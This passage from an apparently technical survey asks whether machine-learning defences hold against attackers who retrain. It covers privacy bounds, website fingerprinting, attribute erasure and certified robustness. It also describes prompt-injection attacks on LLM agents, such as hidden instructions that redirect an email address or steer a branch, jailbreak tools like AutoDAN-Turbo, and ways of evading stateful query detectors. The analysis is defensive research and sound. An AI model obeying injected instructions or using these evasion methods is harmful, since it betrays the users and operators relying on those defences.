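Shan and colleagues point out that a defender can install new trapdoors if an attacker discovers the old ones. This requires retraining the classifier, and anyone who obtains the new classifier can estimate the new signature as Carlini did. The random sample of activations is a better key than a trapdoor because the defender draws it while the classifier is running, so an attacker can't recover it from the weights.

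MELON's secret is partly a key that the defender can change and partly the design of the defence itself. Replacing the summary request with another harmless task might stop an injection that mentions summaries. But MELON always runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and changing that would make it a different defence. An attacker trained against many versions of the harmless task could learn to write injections that take effect only when the user's real request is present, and changing the task again would do little to stop that attacker.

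## Which guarantees hold against every retrained attacker?

A defender who can prove a limit on the best possible attacker doesn't need to hide the defence or guess whether anyone will retrain. The proof has to bound the maximum of U(a,d) over all attackers a, so it has to start from what any attacker can observe or what an attacker's input can influence.

### The total variation bound

Suppose a private bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Let P₀ be the distribution of everything the attacker observes when the bit is 0, and P₁ the distribution when it is 1. Whatever the attacker's training, it ends with a rule that guesses 1 for some set A of observations and 0 for the rest. This rule is right with probability

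½P₁(A) + ½(1 − P₀(A)) = ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

The difference in brackets is largest when A contains exactly the observations that are more likely under P₁ than under P₀. Its value is then the total variation distance, so

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½TV(P₀,P₁).

In the discussion of stealth, this distance compared data with and without a defence, but here it compares data for the two values of the secret. A defence can be obvious to everyone and still make the second distance zero.

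In the flipped-bit example, the distance is |0.8 − 1.6q|, and the formula gives exactly the retrained attacker's results from the first section, such as 90% at q = 1.

The distributions P₀ and P₁ must cover everything the attacker sees. If each release gives a signal that is independently right 70% of the time, an attacker who sees three releases about the same bit can take the majority and be right 78% of the time, so a proof about one release doesn't cover three. The defender also has to know both distributions, which is easy for a coin toss and very hard for web traffic.

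### Estimating the limit for web traffic

With more than two possible secrets, the Bayes error plays the same role. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, used it to bound website fingerprinting attacks. The distribution of Tor traffic for a given page is unknown, so Cherubin estimated the error from recordings of 90 visits to each of 100 pages.

The estimate uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new recording the label of the most similar recording in its training data. With unlimited data, this simple classifier makes at most about twice as many errors as the best possible one. For L equally likely pages, its error R_NN gives a lower limit on the Bayes error R*:

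R* ≥ ((L − 1)/L) × (1 − √(1 − L·R_NN/(L − 1))).

For example, with 100 pages, a nearest-neighbour error of 90% means that every classifier is wrong at least 69% of the time. The table gives the highest accuracy an attacker could reach, calculated from Cherubin's estimates. The decoy pages defence loads a second, random page in the background, and Tamaraw sends packets at fixed intervals and adds dummy packets.

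| Defence | Highest possible accuracy, estimated | Extra packets | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Decoy pages | 57% | 134% | 59% |
| WTF-PAD | 51% | 247% | 0 |
| Tamaraw | 31% | 258% | 341% |

These limits cover any classifier, but only if it uses the features that Cherubin chose, such as the number of incoming packets. Better features lower the limit on the attacker's error. For WTF-PAD, the estimated minimum error was 69.8% with the features of a 2006 attack and 48.6% with those of a 2016 attack. Cherubin saw little improvement in features after 2014 and suggested that they might be approaching the best possible.

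Neural networks then began to learn their own features from the traffic. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues described earlier, one such network was right 90% of the time against WTF-PAD, well above the 51% in the table. Those tests used other recordings and a version of WTF-PAD with much less padding, so they don't directly contradict the estimate. But *DeepSE-WF* (Veicht, Renggli and Barradas, 2022) found that estimates based on hand-made features can greatly overstate a defence's security against deep learning. It estimates the Bayes error from features learned by a neural network, which gives tighter results but makes them depend on that network.

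No choice of features can make the Bayes error lower than it is on the raw recordings. But the nearest-neighbour classifier used to estimate that error learns too slowly from raw packets. In Cherubin's experiments, the minimum errors estimated from raw packets were higher than those from the best features, so they could not be true limits. Nobody can prove how quickly such an estimate converges without further assumptions about the data. The Bayes error holds against every retrained attacker, but an estimate of it is still an experimental result.

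An average over pages can also hide a page with almost no protection. Cherubin repeated the analysis for an attacker who only wants to know whether the user visited one particular page, where guessing is wrong half the time. For the worst-protected page, the attacker's estimated minimum error was at most 2.9% under every defence.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't depend on estimating the distribution of the data, because the defender proves the limit from noise that it adds itself. A randomised training procedure F is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

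P(F(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(F(D′) ∈ S).

Many methods also allow a small extra probability δ on the right-hand side.

Suppose a record was in the training data with probability ½, and an attacker examines the model to decide whether it was. Let t be the probability that the attacker says "member" when that is true, and f the probability of saying it when it is false. Applying the definition to the models that make the attacker say "member", and then to the rest, gives

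(1 − t) + e^ε f ≥ 1 and f + e^ε(1 − t) ≥ 1.

Adding these gives (1 − t + f)(1 + e^ε) ≥ 2. The attacker's accuracy is 1 − (1 − t + f)/2, so it is at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) proved this bound, including a version with δ, in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. At ε = 1, it limits an attacker's accuracy to about 73%. Two earlier proofs, reviewed in *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), gave limits of 82% and 136% at the same ε, the second of which is useless because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The bound can't be improved in general, since *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that an attacker reaches it in some cases.

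| ε | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The guarantee covers attackers who have unlimited computing power, hold the model's weights and know every other training record. It also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the same limit applies to anything computed from the model. A company can therefore release a model with this guarantee permanently, whereas permanent release made photographs very difficult to protect.

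With unequal priors, the model can multiply the attacker's odds that a record is a member by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts with a 10% probability that the record is a member, a model with ε = 1 can raise it to at most 23%. Thudi and colleagues therefore suggest that an organisation with more data than it needs should train on a random subset, which lowers the attacker's starting probability.

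The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to limit how much each example can change the weights in one step and add random noise to the step. This greatly reduces accuracy. According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), the best ordinary models are right about 90% of the time on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 39.2% for a fully private model at ε = 8. The table shows that ε = 8 guarantees little about membership.

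*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google compared it with an ordinary model of similar size and with GPT-2 (2019).

| Model | Easy science questions | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1% | 6.0% |

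Gemma 3 is also a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. Google estimates that private training sets a model back by roughly five years of progress. When Google gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages, it found no sign that the model had memorised how they continued, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some.

Adding differential privacy only during fine-tuning can reduce accuracy less than applying it throughout training, but it doesn't protect the data used in the original training. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 87% to 80% at ε = 8 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B fell from 80% to 48%, where guessing gets about 33%. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered each model's accuracy by only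 another one or two points.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that private training protects against someone who holds the weights, even when a company exposes only the model's outputs. Another way to limit the accuracy lost to private training is to choose a large ε because known attacks still fail. Such a defence may work well in practice, as earlier membership inference experiments found, but the argument for it then rests on attacks already tried.

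The guarantee covers one record at a time. If ten records about the same person enter or leave the data together, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε), and at ε = 1 the limit on accuracy rises above 99.99%. VaultGemma's training could include the same document up to seven times, and its guarantee applies to each copy separately. Humphries and colleagues tested datasets in which members resembled one another more than they resembled non-members, for example because they came from the same hospital region. They found that standard attacks did much better on such data, and that when they split the data into clusters, membership inference could be perfect despite private training.

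Training with differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from learning general patterns, so a classifier trained this way can still predict strangers' politics from their page likes. A defender can instead add differentially private noise to each profile before releasing it. Jia and Gong found that this takes much more noise than AttriGuard, because it makes any two profiles hard to tell apart, even when the city is the only secret and both owners live in the same one.

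### Removing one attribute from a representation

A neural network turns a text or picture into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, which other programs can use. Someone who shares embeddings might want to remove one private attribute from them and keep the other information.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a common way to remove demographic information from text embeddings. They trained one network to predict the sentiment of tweets from an embedding, and a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the same embedding. The race labels were inferred from location and dialect. Training rewarded the first network for making the adversary fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

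The researchers then froze the embeddings and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time on the same data and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the earlier training. Without any adversary, a classifier had reached 64.5%. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the adversary's accuracy was again near 50%, but new classifiers reached 57.3% to 63.1%.

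A likely reason is that the new classifier learned from fixed embeddings, while the adversary had to learn from embeddings that kept changing to defeat it. Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could recover race even from the network's training examples, so the problem was not limited to unseen examples. They tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but no method removed the attribute completely.

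*LEACE* (2023) replaces the adversary with a calculation. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so its average score for a group depends only on the group's average embedding. If every group has the same average embedding, no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (the kind that standard linear training minimises). Equal averages are also necessary for this guarantee.

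LEACE rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. Of all methods of this form that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the embeddings least. Removing gender from the embeddings of short biographies lowered the accuracy of profession predictions from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Two groups can meet the theorem's condition and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose everyone in one group has the value 0, and people in a second group of equal size have −1 or +1 with equal chance. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies, but checking whether the value is 0 identifies the group every time. Even a linear rule that guesses the second group when the value is above ½, and the first otherwise, is right 75% of the time. Standard linear training wouldn't find this rule, because the theorem applies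 to the loss that training minimises, not to the share of correct guesses.

Neural networks can also recover an attribute from real embeddings after LEACE has been applied. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four vision models, then trained new attackers on the edited embeddings. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that an attacker gives a higher score to a random person with the attribute than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model, while neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

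The linear attackers did slightly better than chance because LEACE equalises the averages exactly only on the data used to calculate it. A trained linear classifier scores exactly 0.5 on those data however well it does on new data, so a defender who reports that score has only confirmed the calculation.

He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays shared for detecting a collapsed lung, where the private fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. Many patients with a collapsed lung get a tube, so an attacker who knows only the diagnosis can score 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker using only the embeddings scored lower, at 0.804. The embeddings still revealed something about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because an attacker scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis.

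LEACE also reduced a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis raised this to 0.865, with about the same leakage among patients who share a diagnosis. Neither version stops non-linear attackers. *LEACE* includes a conjecture that no practical method can stop them without damaging the data, unless the defender knows in detail how the data arose.

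### Certified robustness

The same mathematics can protect a classifier from attackers who alter its input. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a given input. The proof holds whether the attacker searches for such a change or trains a model to find one.

One way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning label with probability p. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the distribution of noisy copies moves by a total variation distance of

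2Φ(r/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of the winning label can't fall by more than this. As long as the distance is below p − ½, the label keeps its majority. For p = 90%, the answer is safe for any r up to about 1.05σ, and a sharper analysis raises this to 1.28σ.

The defender has to estimate p by running the classifier on many noisy copies. Because the defender draws the noise, it can calculate the margin of error for this estimate, which it can't do when estimating the Bayes error of web traffic. The extra runs require more computation, and the noise makes the classifier less accurate.

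The certified changes are often small. In a colour picture 224 pixels square, with each value between 0 and 1, an r of 1 covers brightening every value by about 0.0026, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. With p at 90%, certifying an r of 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of 0.78, which would obscure most pictures. A slight rotation can change a picture by much more than an r of 1 while leaving it looking almost the same.

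A certificate also doesn't mean the original answer was right. It offers little against prompt injection, where the attacker can often write a whole email or web page, so there is no small change to bound.

### Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions

For language-model agents, a more promising guarantee comes from the design of the system around the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the part that plans from the part that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

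1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes all the calls to tools such as email.
3. A second language model extracts values from untrusted text, such as an address from a document. It can't send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

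Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to delete the user's files. The plan contains no step that deletes files, and the hidden instruction can't add one. The attacker could still replace the address with their own. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, but the policy can block the agent from sending a confidential report to an address from an untrusted source.

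CaMeL's planning model never sees the injection, so its plan has the same distribution whatever the attacker writes. An attacker therefore gains nothing by training a better model to influence the plan. This guarantee holds against every attacker who controls only the text that the agent reads, provided that the interpreter and the policy have no errors. SecPO, described earlier, instead trains a model to behave as if the injection were absent, which works only as far as the training generalises.

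This design reduces flexibility. It doesn't suit a request such as "do whatever Anna's email asks", because the planning model can't read the email. Somebody also has to write the policies, which will block some legitimate actions if they are strict and may allow the attacker's address if they are lax.

An attacker can still affect anything the plan takes from untrusted text. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, an injection can make the summary false, and the user may act on it. If the plan includes a condition, such as replying only to urgent messages, the attacker can decide which branch runs by making a message look urgent. A retrained attacker may well get better at both attacks.

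CaMeL's plans are written in Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features such as exceptions, which let an error redirect a program, make such plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. For example, if a plan stops with an error only when a private value is negative, anyone who sees that the next email never arrived can infer that the value was negative. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, so that a checker can verify properties of a plan before the plan runs.

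## When is it reasonable to assume that the attacker will not retrain?

Few defences have a proof that covers every attacker, so some designers argue instead that nobody will retrain. Secrecy gives this argument little support, for the reasons given in the section on stealth, so this section assumes that the attacker may know about the defence. It might still not retrain because it can't get enough data or feedback, can't afford the training, would finish only after the defence had changed, or would gain too little.

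### Attackers with limited access

Limited access best supports the assumption that an attacker will not retrain when the attacker can learn only from the real system and each failure is dangerous. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, imagines an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool the face recogniser at an entrance where a guard may arrest anyone it rejects. If each failure carried a 10% chance of arrest, an intruder who needed 20 failures to find the right glasses would have only about a 12% chance of avoiding arrest. But if the recogniser is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy and test glasses at home. Someone trying to get a fake image past an online detector has an even easier task, because uploading from anonymous accounts carries no risk.

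Many attacks need runs of similar queries, so an online service can limit an attacker's practice by looking for them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting them by keeping a record of past queries. It also introduced an attack on such "stateful" defences, in which the attacker transforms each query so that it looks less like the others.

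Some stateful defences keep a separate record for each account, so an attacker can get round them by opening more accounts. Blacklight instead compares each query with queries from all accounts. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), Blacklight's designers estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for Blacklight to clear its record each day. That estimate assumed that the attacker would keep querying in the same way. Feng and colleagues' attack, OARS, learns from rejected queries. Earlier attacks almost never succeeded against the best of four stateful defences, but OARS succeeded almost every time against all four.

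A stricter limit would catch more attacks but also reject more ordinary users, whose queries are sometimes alike. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate that reflect this trade-off. The newer detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) does better, because OARS got past it only by adding a lot of visible noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need as much, but OARS is three years older than the detector, and an attack designed for this detector might need less. Language-model services have a related problem when attackers spread a task over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that effective defences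 need something extra, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for each new identity.

Query limits therefore often work as a price. If retraining takes n queries, the service bans an account after b of them, and a new account costs c, the limit adds about

nc/b

to the attacker's bill. With 10,000 queries, a ban after 20 and accounts at $0.50, that is $250. An identity check that raised the cost of an account to $50 would make it $25,000.

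The limit doesn't help if the attacker can practise elsewhere. An eavesdropper can record its own visits through a defended browser, and attackers trained on one language model often succeed against others. Retraining may also need very little data. In the flipped-bit example with q = 0.75, the old attacker is right 30% of the time and a retrained one 70%, yet an attacker needs only 19 labelled examples to pick the right rule about 97% of the time. Good evidence that the limit prevents retraining would be a curve showing the retrained attacker's success against the number of defended examples, and a reason why attackers can't get enough of them.

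### Retraining that costs too much

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as cryptography does, if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but not if a cluster of GPUs could break it in 24 hours.

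Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defence should aim to "raise the bar". In their economic account, attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources and give up if it takes too many. A defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is therefore still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

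These views are compatible. A day on a GPU cluster says little about the best attack on a defence, but it may still deter someone with little to gain. Retraining pays when

C < g · N · V,

where C is the cost of retraining, g is the extra success rate it brings, N is the number of targets and V is the value of each success. If the attacker would otherwise keep using its old model, g is the retraining gap.

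As an invented example, suppose a real defence has the same success rates as the flipped bit at q = 0.75, so g is 40 percentage points. Renting 64 GPUs for 24 hours at $3 an hour each costs about $4,600, and collecting the data brings the total to $5,000. If each success is worth $10 to the attacker, retraining earns an extra $4 per target on average and breaks even at 1,250 targets.

| Targets | Value of each success | Extra income from retraining | Does it cover $5,000? |
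|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $4 | No |
| 1 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | $10 | $4,000 | No |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $4,000,000 | Yes |

Making retraining ten times as expensive would raise the break-even point to 12,500 targets. This would deter an attacker with a few thousand targets but not one who attacks a million people.

The number of targets matters because the attacker pays for training only once. Spread over a million targets, $5,000 is half a cent each. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which trains adversarial policies against teams of agents such as drone swarms, points out that a manufacturer may sell the same frozen policy to many customers. Anyone who trains an adversary against that policy then threatens all of them. A customer who reasons that nobody would spend $5,000 to defeat one cheap drone is overlooking the other drones that run the same policy.

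Somebody can also sell or publish a retrained attacker, which reduces C for everyone else to the purchase price or to zero. Even an outdated attacker can lower C. In Go, fine-tuning an earlier adversary took under 1% of the computation used to train the victim.

A search that starts again for each target doesn't become cheaper per target in this way as the number of targets grows. Successful searches against SecPO, one of the stronger language-model defences described earlier, cost $34.90 each on average. An attacker that cost $5,000 to train and almost nothing to run would be cheaper after about 140 successes, if it succeeded as often.

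Researchers seldom publish the figures needed for this calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Most attack papers count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

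As in Go, experiments can only put an upper limit on C. A defender who relies on cost therefore needs a wide margin, and should record when the estimate was made, since computing and labour costs change.

### Defences that change first

If a defender replaces the defence every T days, retraining takes L days and the attacker reaches r targets a day, the retrained attacker gets to use its new model on only

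N = r(T − L)

targets before the next change. With 100 targets a day and three days of training, a monthly change leaves 2,700 targets. At $4 each, these bring in $10,800, so retraining for $5,000 pays. A weekly change leaves 400 targets and $1,600, so it doesn't.

But an attacker rarely has to start from scratch. If fine-tuning the last model takes one day and costs $500, the weekly change still leaves 600 targets, worth $2,400 in total, and retraining is profitable again. An old model may also keep working without fine-tuning, as the attacker trained on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did against version 1.3. The defender therefore has to show both that the change comes quickly and that it makes old training useless.

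Goodfellow proposed models that keep changing after deployment because frozen ones are vulnerable to a very simple attack. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of ordinary images. An attacker submits images until one is misclassified, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then keeps resubmitting that image. Over 10,000 submissions, the classifier is wrong about 99.5% of the time. To keep the error rate under this attack below 5%, its error rate on ordinary images would have to be about one in 10,000. Randomizing the classifier's answers doesn't solve the problem if there is any image for which a wrong answer is the most likely, because the attacker can repeat that image.

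A model that changed after each mistake could avoid repeating it. Goodfellow proposes this as a research agenda rather than a tested defence. He acknowledges that updates can ruin a model, and that nobody knows how to verify in advance that the updates will remain reliable.

Ma and colleagues tested more modest changes in two simulated team games. Retraining the victims against the adversary wasn't enough, and fine-tuning them or using an ensemble of policies reduced the attack's success only moderately. They suggest updating policies periodically or making the ensemble more varied. But if the victim rotates among a fixed set of policies, an attacker can train against the whole set.

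Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when the defence keeps learning. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studied a censor whose classifier reads the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection and blocks forbidden applications. The defence, also called NetGuise, pads and delays packets so that the connection resembles a chosen permitted application. In each round, the censor trained a new classifier on the original traffic plus the latest disguised traffic, correctly labelled. NetGuise then trained a new disguise. The table shows how often the disguised traffic passed as the chosen application.

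| Rounds of retraining by the censor | NetGuise's success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% |
| 1 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 43.5% |

The strongest rival method ended at 17.8%. NetGuise lost less in each round, so continual retraining clearly helps it. But NetGuise always responded last, so the figures don't measure how well a disguise works after the censor has retrained against it and before NetGuise responds. The censor also trained only on the latest round's disguises.

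In addition, NetGuise could see all 30 packets before deciding how to alter the first. When it had to act packet by packet, as it would on a live connection, its average success before any retraining was only 33.2% on this dataset and 5.6% on another. The censor could also read 50 packets instead of 30, which was quicker than four rounds of retraining and cut NetGuise's success from 82.4% to 43.6%, because NetGuise altered only the first 30.

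Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, built a defence for language-model agents that learns from attacks without changing the agent's weights. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system writes a general rule for recognising and handling such cases, and adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions in later tasks.

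The defence reduced the success rate of an attack called X-Teaming from 50% to 7.8% against an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a separate test on GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues compared a rulebook that kept growing with one they froze after the first 100 harmful requests. X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with the growing ones, so most of the protection came from rules learned early. A second attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 98 of 100 requests without the defence and 10 with it, and the median number of attempts per success rose from 3 to 11.5.

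These attackers revised their prompts within a fixed number of queries but did not retrain their models. The defence can learn only from attacks that reach it and that the judge recognises. If an attacker trains privately on its own copy of the agent, the defence cannot learn from that attacker until the real attack begins. The agents in these tests used open models, which anyone can copy.

### Too little to gain

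*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes malware detectors that rely on attackers not retraining. Their users assume that a motivated attacker could fool the detectors, so they deploy them where attackers have little reason to try. A detector might look for known malware used by unsophisticated attackers, or sort programs that have already done harm so that the right expert examines each one.

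The attacker's gain also depends on how many people use the defence. If a share s of the N targets use it, retraining adds only g · s · N · V. In the example with a million targets, a defence that 0.1% of them use costs the attacker $4,000 in lost income, which is less than the price of retraining. At 1%, the loss is $40,000. A defence can therefore protect its first users because it is rare and stop working as it becomes popular, so success in a small trial is not evidence that it will survive wide adoption.

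An attacker may also not retrain because there is an easier method. Gilmer and colleagues discuss research on stickers that keep a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign. Somebody who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The attacker then never retrains, but the defence hasn't prevented the crash. A test should therefore cover every practical way of reaching the attacker's goal, including those that don't involve the model.

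A small measured gap is not enough to show that the attacker gains little from retraining, because the retraining may have failed, as it first did against GPT-5.6.

### What real attackers do

The dispute over realistic attackers is partly about who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues complain that research on small image changes mostly studies abstract games unconnected with any particular threat, and they ask researchers to state the order of moves and whether the game repeats. A defence that reacts to known attacks can be useful if the attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, because the inputs then come from a fixed distribution and the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the method does depend on the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

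Realistic assumptions about the attacker don't always help the defender, however. The attackers in their examples from practice have more freedom than those in most research. A spammer can write any email that carries the advertisement, and people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious cropping.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which the attacker had used gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the others used tricks known for decades. The researchers acknowledge they can't prove that real attackers never compute gradients.

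This is good evidence that attackers try easy methods first, but weaker evidence that they won't retrain. The attackers had no reason to try anything harder while the old tricks still worked, and a defence that stops those tricks gives them a reason. The evidence is also from 2022, and language models can now automate much of the trial and error. Attackers can also adapt without the defender's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. A data broker that refits a classifier on new profiles needs gradients only from its own model.

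*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the realism argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients, and its operators don't let them query it, so the paper considers most defences against gradient-based attacks poor value. That is a reasonable basis for deciding which attacks to spend money defending against, but it doesn't show that a detector is safe from attackers who learn from which intrusions succeed.

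Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defence is cautious for some claims and generous for others. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who add misleading points to a model's training data without knowing which defence it uses. The researchers chose this setting because defences differ so much and they wanted one attack to test them all. Their attack got past existing defences, and knowing the defence could only have helped it, so the assumption makes this result more convincing. But they also test their own defence, BayesClean, against attackers who don't know about it, and there the assumption favours the defence.

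*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) makes a narrower claim for a detector. The attack hides stolen data in the lists of numbers that a company stores to make its documents searchable. Standard statistical detectors caught many versions of the attack but missed small rotations of the numbers. After also testing an attacker that adapted to the detectors, Wanger recommends them only as a first filter. To protect the data, Wanger proposes digital signatures, which reveal any later change as long as the signing key stays secret.

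### What a defence paper should report

A paper that relies on attackers not retraining should still test the defence against one that does. It should report the success rate with no defence, the oblivious attacker's success rate and the highest rate any retrained attacker achieved. It should also give the budget for retraining, including the number of defended examples or queries, the computation, the people's time and any existing model the attacker started from. Without the budget, a reader can't tell whether a low success rate is due to a strong defence or to too little effort spent on the attack.

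The paper should then state what would make its claim false, in terms that others can check. For limited access, this might be a number of labelled examples. For a changing defence, it might be a retraining time shorter than the interval between updates.

In the break-even example, the attacker's success rate is 90% without the defence. With the defence, it is 30% for the old attacker and 70% for one retrained at a cost of $5,000. These figures would support the claim that retraining doesn't pay while fewer than 1,250 people use the defence and each success is worth at most $10. The claim would fail if either number rose above its limit, if retraining became cheaper, or if somebody published a retrained attacker. It would also need a margin for better attackers that testing missed. If one could reach 90% for the same $5,000, retraining would pay from 834 users at $10 per success.
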